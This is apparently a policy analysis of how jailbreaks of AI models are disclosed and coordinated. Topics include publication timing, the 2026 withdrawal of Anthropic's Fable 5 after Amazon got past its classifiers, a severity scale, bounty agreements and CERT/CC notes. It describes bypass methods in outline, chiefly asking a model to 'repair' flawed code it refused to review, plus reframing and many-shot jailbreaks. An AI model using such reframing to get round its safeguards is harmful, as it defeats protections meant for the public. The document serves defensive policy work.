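The last two rows show how easily the conclusion changes. A jailbreak adds little when people can already strip D's safeguards, so a week of exposure might count for only a fifth of a unit. The best date is then week 6 again, although the total for week 12 is almost the same. In the bottom row, the attack is dangerous but hosts and businesses respond to the warning, so only a fifth of each model's use is still exposed by week 12. Week 12 is then best, and waiting a year more than doubles the total. The finder can influence how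 hosts respond by getting good material to them early.

### Should a finder stay silent for good?

Under an exception in its published policy, Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good if disclosed, especially about open-weight models and other systems where nobody could feasibly patch the flaw. Its examples include specific details that would help someone make dangerous biological or chemical materials. The exception has no time limit, and it lets Transluce tell developers and hosts more than it tells the public. Because the examples all concern dangerous details, the policy more clearly supports keeping such details out of a paper than hiding that a flaw exists.

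A jailbreak of D may have no feasible fix, so Transluce might also decide case by case whether to give advance notice. It would consider whether the developer is likely to fix the problem in the time available and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

The argument for permanent silence is that publication can't lead to a repair of the downloaded copies, but it does tell every attacker how to exploit them. If only the finder knows the method, the cost model's result of 52 weeks or more is correct under the model's assumptions.

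But the finder can't know that. Suppose there is a 2% chance each week that an attacker discovers the method and uses it quietly. After w weeks the chance that no attacker has it is 0.98^w, so another week of secrecy about two models like D prevents 2 × 0.98^w units of harm instead of 2. In week 15 that falls below the 1.5 units of harm that a week of secrecy causes. The 1.5 already includes some risk of rediscovery, so this calculation counts that risk twice. If removing it leaves 1 unit, waiting stops being worthwhile in week 35. At a 0.2% weekly chance, waiting the full year would still do the least harm. The case for permanent withholding depends on this unmeasured rate more than on anything else in the model. Permanent withholding is a bad choice for a simple trick that several groups are close to finding, and a better one for an attack that took months of specialist work.

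Keeping an attack secret also delays research, since the later defences against many-shot jailbreaking built on Anthropic's published work. If whoever finds an attack tells only D's developer, the next open-weight model from a company nobody briefed will probably have the same flaw. Businesses choosing between D and a safer model won't know that D is less safe.

Among the security benefits of openness, Tse and colleagues list defenders' ability to inspect a model and run it on their own systems. They also cite work arguing that outsiders find and fix flaws in open systems sooner, but add that this depends on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's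 chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

Delangue and Papadatos are discussing whether to release models, but their arguments also apply to publishing flaws. Delangue's argument supports publishing to the extent that defenders can use the information, as hosts and businesses can when an attack targets D's users. Papadatos's objection is strongest for flaws where most of those affected will be slow to act.

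*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether people should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which might make private disclosure unnecessary. That presumption is now reasonable for jailbreaks of downloaded models, since users can remove the safeguards anyway. It would be a mistake to extend it to hosted models, where safeguards can work, or to attacks on users who don't know they are at risk.

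Publishing a general description and withholding the working material is a better compromise than silence, though it protects less than it used to. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A vague description of a jailbreak would give such a model less to work from, because a software fix shows exactly where the fault is. But attackers without much skill can increasingly pay to have a model fill in missing details. For an attack as easy to describe as many-shot jailbreaking, even a general description reveals nearly everything an attacker needs.

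For most attacks on D, the finder should give the developer and hosts full details at the start, and publish a general account when the closed models' fixes are ready, or by week 12 at the latest. The finder can keep prompts and code that mainly help attackers private for longer, while sharing them with researchers it has checked. It should review this decision about every six months, and release the material once others have published something equivalent or few people still run the model.

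## What happened when Amazon found a way past Anthropic's safeguards in 2026?

The publication dates worked out so far assume that people warned about an attack will use the time to build a fix. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and both Anthropic and the US government heard about it. Three days after the model's launch, although Amazon had not published anything, the government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide for nearly three weeks.

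### The launch and the finding

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest hacking models so they can find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers to block requests for help with hacking. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

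Amazon hosts Claude for its cloud customers, belongs to Glasswing and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It also sells its own Nova models. Its researchers found the bypass while stress-testing Fable 5 in launch week, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

The fullest public description of the method comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic privately sent her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which required it to find the flaws. The researchers then turned its output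 by hand, in several steps, into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

### Who knew, and when

Herrera and Nolan say that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic". Kahn (2026) had written in the same magazine three days earlier, in *‘Fix this code’*, that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic or why it had tested the model. Neither company appears to have given a date. If the tests began after the release on 9 June, Anthropic knew at most about two days before officials did.

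Accounts differ on how officials learned of the finding. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites sources who describe a more deliberate approach, saying Amazon called officials that night to share a report on how it had gained access to parts of Mythos. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

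At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios, which did not name them. It isn't clear whether they had broken Fable's safeguards themselves or were passing on what they had heard about Amazon's work.

The accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, cited a "national security threat" without details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. If the official is right, Anthropic had several hours to offer a compromise. Herrera and Nolan's source close to Anthropic said there had been no earlier sign that the government saw Fable as a threat.

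Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

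According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic complained that the evidence against Fable was only "verbal", while the administration referred to a "highly credible trusted partner". Moussouris's account suggests that Anthropic already had Amazon's paper when the order came, so the complaint was probably about what the government had supplied.

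Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by that weekend, but talks ended on 16 June without agreement. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then the method was public. Moussouris had described it in her blog post, and Kahn's headline on 15 June included the key phrase. If the model had still been in service, this would have been a leak about two weeks before the fix was ready. It came through a reviewer the developer had chosen, and such reviewers are easy to leave off an embargo list. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has said whether Amazon agreed to let an outsider see the paper.

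### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also names eight models that tried the single exploit demonstration, and all of them could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model than Fable. Anthropic ran these tests in defence of its own product and has not published the prompts or outputs. Its main conclusion is still plausible, because Moussouris read the paper and reached a similar view.

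Moussouris called the government's response wildly disproportionate, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. She thought the researchers had not bypassed a safeguard, because people who defend software need a model to repair code, explain the repair and write tests for it. Anthropic had picked her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic, in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), that it wasn't paying her. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Their support is weaker evidence about Amazon's finding, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

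Officials thought the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, and they had some reason for alarm. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and Fable's safeguards were what separated it from Mythos. Someone had got past one of those safeguards within two days. Outside testers had also done so before the launch. CNAS notes that, by Anthropic's account, the UK's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. An official worried about the safeguards as a whole would not have been very reassured that this particular request was harmless.

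Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access, "rather than dismissing [it] as isolated". Anthropic could have quickly made its classifiers stricter for requests like Amazon's while it investigated. That would have annoyed programmers, but much less than losing the model.

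But the order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had a model with fewer safeguards, so a bypass of Fable's classifiers was no reason to cut them off. Other disputes may explain why the order was so broad. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials were unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 due to get Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of links to China. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. Amazon's warning may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it.

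According to press accounts, officials in the talks wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. If those accounts are right, the demand was unrealistic. Anthropic says such safeguards are probably impossible for any model, and many specialists agree. A government can reasonably ask how much a bypass helps an attacker and how quickly the developer will respond, but if any bypass were enough to withdraw a model, no leading model could stay on sale.

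### What the fix achieved

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but Anthropic gave no figure for how many more harmless requests it blocks as a result. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes it to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker whom the new classifier stops may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, which answers instead. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the bypass was minor, but it also means that the fix did little for security and mainly burdened legitimate users. The fix does at least close one way of getting Fable itself to do such work, which matters if Fable would go further than Opus on harder code.

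Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. She was wrong if she meant that nobody could block the technique, but right that blocking it would make the model less useful to defenders. After the model's return she published a follow-up headed "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders". On 6 October Anthropic expanded a scheme that gives qualifying security professionals a version with fewer blocks (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026), so the restrictions now fall on defenders who can't or won't go through the checks.

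### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. When Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

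The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days earlier, three of which closely match these.

| Axis on the CJS scale | What it measures | Low score | High score | Closest CNAS axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | Unlocks |
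| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many different tasks | Universality |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and prompting skill an attack takes | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | None |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | A trusted reporter keeps it confidential, or finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public | Diffusion |

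CNAS's remaining axis, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also through long tasks that a model carries out on its own. The CJS scale has no equivalent, although a hacking model could do the most damage during long tasks.

In one of Anthropic's worked examples, someone jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The grader first scores capability gain, which is what the attacker can now do that they couldn't do before. The flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the score is 0. Under the draft rules, a 0 on this axis makes the jailbreak CJS-0. The grader doesn't score the other three axes, so it doesn't matter whether the jailbreak works the first time or is widely available online.

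If the same thing had happened in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, capability gain would have been above 0, the other axes would have counted, and the jailbreak would have received a higher level for the same model behaviour. Anthropic gives its highest level, CJS-4, to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

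Anthropic's tests found that older models could do the same work, so Amazon's finding would score 0 or close to it on capability gain. Anthropic was arguing this point with the government when it began drafting the scale, which lets a low score on capability gain override the other scores. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible, but officials could reply that a single harmless output doesn't show how much more the same technique might extract.

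The total sets a minimum level. Graders can raise it, for instance when no near-term fix exists, but can't lower it. A confidential jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability, so a finder who publishes it can push its total into a higher band, which might prompt a stronger government response against the developer.

The scale also doesn't measure how many models a jailbreak works on. Breadth measures only the number of tasks, so an attack that works on one company's product would get the same breadth score as one that works on five. The single-company attack might even score higher on capability gain, if a grader treated the other four jailbroken models as tools that attackers already have. A simple remedy would be to compare each model only with what people can get without the jailbreak, and to list the affected models beside the score.

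Another criticism draws on the history of CVSS, the 0-to-10 score for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its proposal. In Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security practitioner writes that organisations used CVSS for years to decide which flaws to fix first, although it ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected system does. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot and a jailbroken agent with access to a company's live systems could likewise get the same CJS level. He would prefer an independent body to own the standard, and suggests merging it with a broader AI scoring system from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. He is a founding member of the OWASP project, but his concern about companies grading their own products applies whichever body takes over the standard.

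In late November 2026 Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft. No later version seems to be public, and no other developer, including the three named as partners, appears to have said it uses the scale. In *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, the commentator mtslive doubts that Amazon's example was a good one but credits the episode with prompting wider cooperation on jailbreaks.

### What the case does to the incentive to share

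People who report a flaw to a company can wait months for an answer. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, he got only an automated reply. Amazon's finding was much weaker, yet the model was off the market a day after Jassy's calls. Anyone who feels ignored, or who wants a rival's product withdrawn, now knows that calling Washington can be far more effective, and the government's quick action on a competitor's word will invite more such calls. There is no evidence that commercial motives drove Amazon or the five unnamed companies, and Amazon stood to lose money as an investor.

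The case is a good reason for companies to answer warnings quickly. A developer may be right that a flaw is narrow, but if it also puts a temporary block in place, it can show officials that it acted.

The effect on briefings is more worrying, because a laboratory that warns its competitors now has to consider that one of them might take the warning to the government. When Anthropic warned its competitors about many-shot jailbreaking in 2024, it was also telling them that Claude was vulnerable. Suppose a laboratory briefs five rivals today, and each has a 2% chance of setting off a suspension like Fable's. The chance of at least one doing so is about 10%, so if the suspension lasted 18 or 19 days, the expected loss would be nearly two days of service. These figures are invented, but whatever the real loss, the laboratory would bear it while much of the benefit went to its rivals' customers.

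If there is also a 10% chance that a rival finds the flaw unaided and reports it, staying quiet doesn't lower the laboratory's risk, and if that happened the laboratory would have to explain why it hadn't mentioned a flaw it knew about. Briefing still looks like the better choice for an attack that others are likely to find. Laboratories are most tempted to keep quiet about obscure attacks, which are also the ones rivals most need to be told about.

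Companies with leading models have the most to lose if the government issues such an order again. An administration official told Axios that other models were not security threats because they fell short of the standard set by Mythos, and that any model at that level would have to go through the government. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because it relied on powers never meant for models that people reach over the internet. It is uncertain whether the government would issue another.

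Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response and hand over its threat reports before publishing them. Officials will then depend less on a competitor calling to tell them about a jailbreak. A company briefing Anthropic should also assume that US officials may hear about the attack. An American laboratory might not mind, but a Chinese or European one might hold back details or say nothing, and Chinese developers already seem to be outside most briefings.

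Governments have a claim to early notice. They run services on these models and can warn hospitals or power companies. In the Meltdown case, the US emergency team learned of the flaws only from the public announcement. But a finder can't rely on an embargo to stop a government from acting on what it has been told. If nobody is using a jailbreak yet, the finder should tell the developer first and agree on a date, perhaps seven days later, to tell the government. That is several times longer than Anthropic seems to have had.

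The developer could use that week to put a temporary block in place and try the same requests on other models. Officials would then receive Amazon's evidence and Anthropic's comparison together. CNAS wants government testers to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on a range of models before deciding on a response. Here that would have meant checking a few pieces of code on about eight models. That should take days at most, and the government could have done it before the order instead of during the suspension.

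## Which channels can carry a warning between competitors?

A finder who knows the right person at every affected company can call them all on the same day. Most finders don't know those people, and even a large laboratory may need its lawyers' approval before it discusses a weakness with a rival. By late 2026 the other options were a private agreement among six companies, individual developers' reporting programmes, and a few neutral organisations that pass reports on. Each leaves out some developers a finder would want to warn.

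### The agreement among six companies

The Frontier Model Forum announced on 28 March 2025 that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which is tampering with a model's training data. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and members can share what they know about likely attackers. Capabilities of concern are those that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

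The Forum had tried out briefings before the agreement existed. It helped notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published, but it didn't say which papers they came from or how early the notice came. Many-shot jailbreaking may have been one of them. If so, the Forum's account is the closest thing to outside confirmation of that briefing. Mistral, whose model was also vulnerable, isn't a member and would have needed a separate warning.

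Rivals who exchange information about their products can run into antitrust law, which restricts cooperation that harms competition. The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' lawyers to define what firms could share, and says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust rules. Its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine purposes for which recipients may use what they learn, all related to safety or security. A company that receives a jailbreak may use it to generate training data, improve its defences or look for the same weakness in its own systems. Using it to show customers that a rival's chatbot is unsafe would fit none of the nine purposes. The Forum doesn't appear to have published the information-sharing agreement, so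 outsiders can't tell what would happen to a member that did this.

The Forum's February 2026 report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, covers the first year. Members had shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols. The repositories are probably the most valuable, because working examples help a developer much more than a description. The Forum also used the shared material to write guidance and build test datasets on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

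The Forum said in May that the sharing had led to "concrete" improvements at member firms, but didn't describe any. It hasn't published how many jailbreaks members shared, which firms supplied them, how long before publication they did so, or how many the recipients then blocked. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a non-profit's assessment of AI companies, called the details of implementation and use "unclear" in November 2025. The progress update three months later clarified only what kinds of material members had exchanged. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the two finders who criticised how companies handle reports, asked in August 2026 for figures on how much members use the channel. Publishing a yearly total and a typical time to fix wouldn't help attackers. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether members share a jailbreak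 every week or have shared only three in total.

The Forum's clearest limit is its membership. Skeleton Key worked on models from six developers, and two of them, Mistral and Cohere, are not members. Neither is xAI (now SpaceXAI), whose Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests. In February the Forum planned to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies. Its director still counted the same six members in June, and no pilot seems to have been announced since. The Forum does include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build their own models and host other companies' models, so a warning sent through it could reach the largest hosts if those firms pass it to the right staff.

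The Forum argues that its narrow scope brings together the teams who build the defences and gives them information they can use. It says a vague or open-ended mandate can produce too much material of little value, or too little because nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it. Those are good reasons to limit the kinds of information members share, but not to exclude a developer whose model is known to be vulnerable.

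The law may be a harder obstacle to expansion. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked Congress on 4 June for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Eight days later the government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order restricted access to the models but, as far as is known, not descriptions of their flaws. Still, an American company's lawyers could reasonably hesitate to approve a detailed message about a model's hacking safeguards to a developer in Paris or Beijing.

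### What a bug-bounty agreement forbids

Independent researchers can't use the Forum's channel. Their best-paid option is a bug bounty, in which a company pays for reports of flaws. The two bounties that cover the most dangerous jailbreaks come with non-disclosure agreements.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted applicants must sign an agreement. They may then say publicly that the programme exists and that they are in it, but without Anthropic's express consent they may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, "even resolved ones", or share the test questions, classifier details or information about the models under test.

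In July 2026, OpenAI made its bounty for biological jailbreaks a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement. The earlier version's agreement covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). OpenAI's separate *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks.

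Suppose a researcher in both programmes finds one attack that defeats both companies' models. If she reports it to Anthropic, telling OpenAI looks like disclosure outside Anthropic's programme, so she needs Anthropic's consent first. If she starts with OpenAI, its agreement creates the same problem. She might argue that she is free to report what she saw on each company's own model, but both reports would describe the same method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous. A careful researcher would probably tell one company and wait, leaving the other exposed.

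Anthropic has more freedom than the researcher. Participants agree that it may use, store, share or publish whatever they submit, for safety research and related purposes, so it could pass a reported jailbreak to the other five members of the Forum the same day. Its published terms don't commit it to do so, and neither company appears to say how often it forwards jailbreaks. A company could solve most of the problem without making anything public by committing to forward any jailbreak that seems likely to transfer, or release the researcher to do so, within seven days or so.

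Companies have decent reasons for some secrecy. Participants see questions about biological weapons and learn how the classifiers respond, and a jailbreak that leaks before the fix could do serious harm. These reasons don't justify a permanent ban on discussing attacks that no longer work, or a ban on telling a competitor in confidence. The rules may also undermine the secrecy companies want, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers choose to post their findings on X instead. They propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait, and allow disclosure to governments and other affected developers.

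### Anthropic's exception for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic already allows much of this in one programme. On 30 June 2026, when it announced the return of Fable 5, it launched an unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of that model on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Researchers can use the channel without signing a non-disclosure agreement and may warn other affected vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers may also publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

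Anthropic gives the opposite answer in its biological programme on whether a finder may warn a rival. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The timing makes this plausible. Cybersecurity also has an old custom, which biology lacks, of reporting flaws to everyone affected. Anthropic follows this custom in its policy for ordinary security flaws, which asks researchers who find a vulnerability in several AI services to send each organisation a separate report.

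The newer programme covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic promised round-the-clock monitoring of its main submission channels and immediate temporary measures against the most severe jailbreaks, but it didn't promise to tell other developers. The researcher has to do that, and must find a working address at each company. For xAI, that address could be the one that sent Barton-Cooper an automated reply.

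### CERT/CC and the jailbreaks of 2025

CERT/CC can take over that work. In January 2025 it handled a jailbreak that affected only ChatGPT, described in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), and published it with a reply from OpenAI thanking the reporter. Three months later it handled a much wider case.

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), published on 25 April 2025, describes two attacks that different people had reported. Both disguised a harmful request by changing its framing, and almost identical wording worked on every affected service. One attack affected products from eight companies. The note gives the date on which CERT/CC notified each vendor.

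| Vendor | Notified in 2025 | Notice before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 days | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 days | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 days | None |
| X (for Grok) | 8 April | 17 days | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | Unknown | No entry |

This is the best public record of a briefing about a jailbreak because it contains the names and dates missing from nearly all the finders' own accounts. CERT/CC described the two methods in general terms and printed no prompts.

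A coordinator can also reach companies that individual finders leave out. Finders rarely include a Chinese developer on their own lists of recipients, but CERT/CC notified DeepSeek on the first day, along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Forum's agreement would have reached five of the eight companies, but not DeepSeek, Mistral or xAI.

CERT/CC's coverage was still uneven. X got a third as much notice as OpenAI, and the vendor list omits Microsoft even though CERT/CC named Copilot among the affected products. Microsoft may have learned of the attacks some other way.

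The companies' responses to the warning are much less clear. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had supplied statements and changed their services to block the attacks, but its note includes a statement from only one, DeepSeek. The others may have replied less formally. DeepSeek said it considered the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its system's architecture, and that the model had invented the supposedly leaked internal details in the example. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak but also listed it among the services on which that jailbreak worked. A form for vendors to report whether they have a flaw suits software better than jailbreaks, because companies can agree about what a model did and still disagree about whether it counts as a flaw.

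OpenAI replied in January but not in April. Two cases are too few to generalise from, but a company may feel less need to respond to a warning about a weakness it shares with seven others.

### FLARE-AI and rules for evaluators

FLARE-AI, the common reporting system introduced earlier, lets anyone fill in one report about any general-purpose AI system, which the software is meant to send to everyone who needs it (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. When it went live as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

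CERT/CC is one of the routes. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how reports are handled there. A report arrives in VINCE, CERT/CC's case management software. Staff at CERT/CC and in a sister team for AI security incidents review it and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. They can also list the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. FLARE-AI therefore connects reporters to an existing coordinator, which makes it more useful than its short list of recipients suggests.

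Automatic routing is risky for a universal jailbreak that still works, since every recipient makes a leak more likely. A finder would do better to put a general description in the form and send the working prompts only after CERT/CC has identified a contact at each company.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for independent testers, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations of AI. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. A company or rival evaluator should therefore be able to look up in advance what a tester intends to do with any flaws they find, though AEF-1 doesn't carry warnings itself.

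Transluce says in its policy that it "will generally" warn the developer of a system with a security vulnerability, but only that it "may" share details with hosts and with other developers whose systems the flaw could also affect. This wording lets Transluce withhold details from recipients it doesn't trust, but other affected developers can't count on a warning.

The policy also makes an exception for non-disclosure agreements. Developers sometimes give Transluce special access to a system under such an agreement, which may prevent it from following the policy. Transluce promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the contract allows. A professional evaluator can thus end up like a bounty hunter, knowing that an attack probably works on a competitor's model but unable to say so. Evaluators have more bargaining power than individual researchers, and they can most easily secure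 the right to warn other developers before they sign.

### The clearinghouse in the June executive order

Section 2(d) of a US executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI innovation and security also set up a clearinghouse. Anthropic, which has promised to take part, calls it an "interagency cybersecurity vulnerability clearinghouse". That description suggests it handles software flaws, which AI models now find in large numbers, and there is no public sign that it accepts flaws in the models themselves. Anthropic mentions the clearinghouse alongside its promise to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, but doesn't say those notices would go there. "Interagency" also suggests that government departments run it for themselves, so even if it did accept jailbreaks, a warning sent there might never reach another developer.

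Someone who finds a jailbreak shouldn't rely on the clearinghouse to pass on a warning unless the government says it handles jailbreaks. The closest existing equivalent is CERT/CC, whose notes on jailbreaks are sponsored by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Some foreign developers may distrust that connection, though the Chinese developer DeepSeek did respond to CERT/CC.

### Proposals for a shared coordinator

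Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that people reported harms from AI ad hoc, while software flaws had a settled reporting process, and proposed adapting that process to machine learning. The next year, 34 specialists in computing, law, security and policy developed the case for a common system for reporting AI flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

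*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a three-part plan as a call for developers to invest in independent researchers. Researchers would describe flaws in a standard format, so that developers could sort and reproduce them quickly. Developers would run broad disclosure programmes and give legal protection to outsiders who test in good faith. Better infrastructure would then distribute each report to all the providers it might concern. FLARE-AI, which Longpre and Ghosh helped build, attempts to provide the reporting format and the distribution, but only developers or legislators can grant the legal protection.

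Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan focuses on jailbreaks and gives the coordinator more power. An independent organisation would accept reports year-round and check the identity of people who submit them. It would grade each jailbreak against a rubric written with all the leading laboratories, and bring in outside specialists to judge whether a dangerous answer is accurate. It would notify every affected laboratory and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited embargo, and host shared datasets for training classifiers. After the embargo, the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded jointly by the laboratories. The organisation would publish aggregate figures on the number and severity of the jailbreaks it received and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

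The two plans would suit different reports. A nurse who notices that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about doses shouldn't have to prove her identity to a clearinghouse, and *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* is written with people like her in mind. Someone with a working method for extracting weapons instructions from four models needs a more guarded channel, and the added protection is worth the delay of an identity check.

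The grading Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would also reduce a conflict of interest. Companies now grade jailbreaks of their own models, mostly using unpublished rubrics, and a low grade is good publicity. Until a coordinator exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that independent experts hear appeals, that senior management approve any decision to overrule an expert, and that companies publish how often this happens. Anthropic's draft severity scale is a start, but it covers only cyber jailbreaks and leaves the grading to whoever applies it.

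### Would a coordinator work?

An organisation that holds every unfixed jailbreak would be an attractive target, because a thief who broke into it would get everyone's attacks instead of only those known to a single developer. If it received one serious jailbreak a week and published or deleted each after 45 days, it would hold six or seven live attacks at any time. If it also kept old attacks as training data for classifiers, it would have 52 after a year, and many would still work with small changes because most fixes are incomplete.

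The coordinator could store much less if it kept only a contact list, a general description and the relevant dates, while the finder sent encrypted prompts straight to each developer. But the coordinator couldn't then grade severity, because its specialists need to see what the attack extracts. A reasonable compromise is to let a few graders work with the full attack on an isolated system, delete it once they agree on a grade, and leave training data with the developers. The Forum's members already hold shared jailbreak repositories, so part of this risk already exists, spread over six companies with large security teams.

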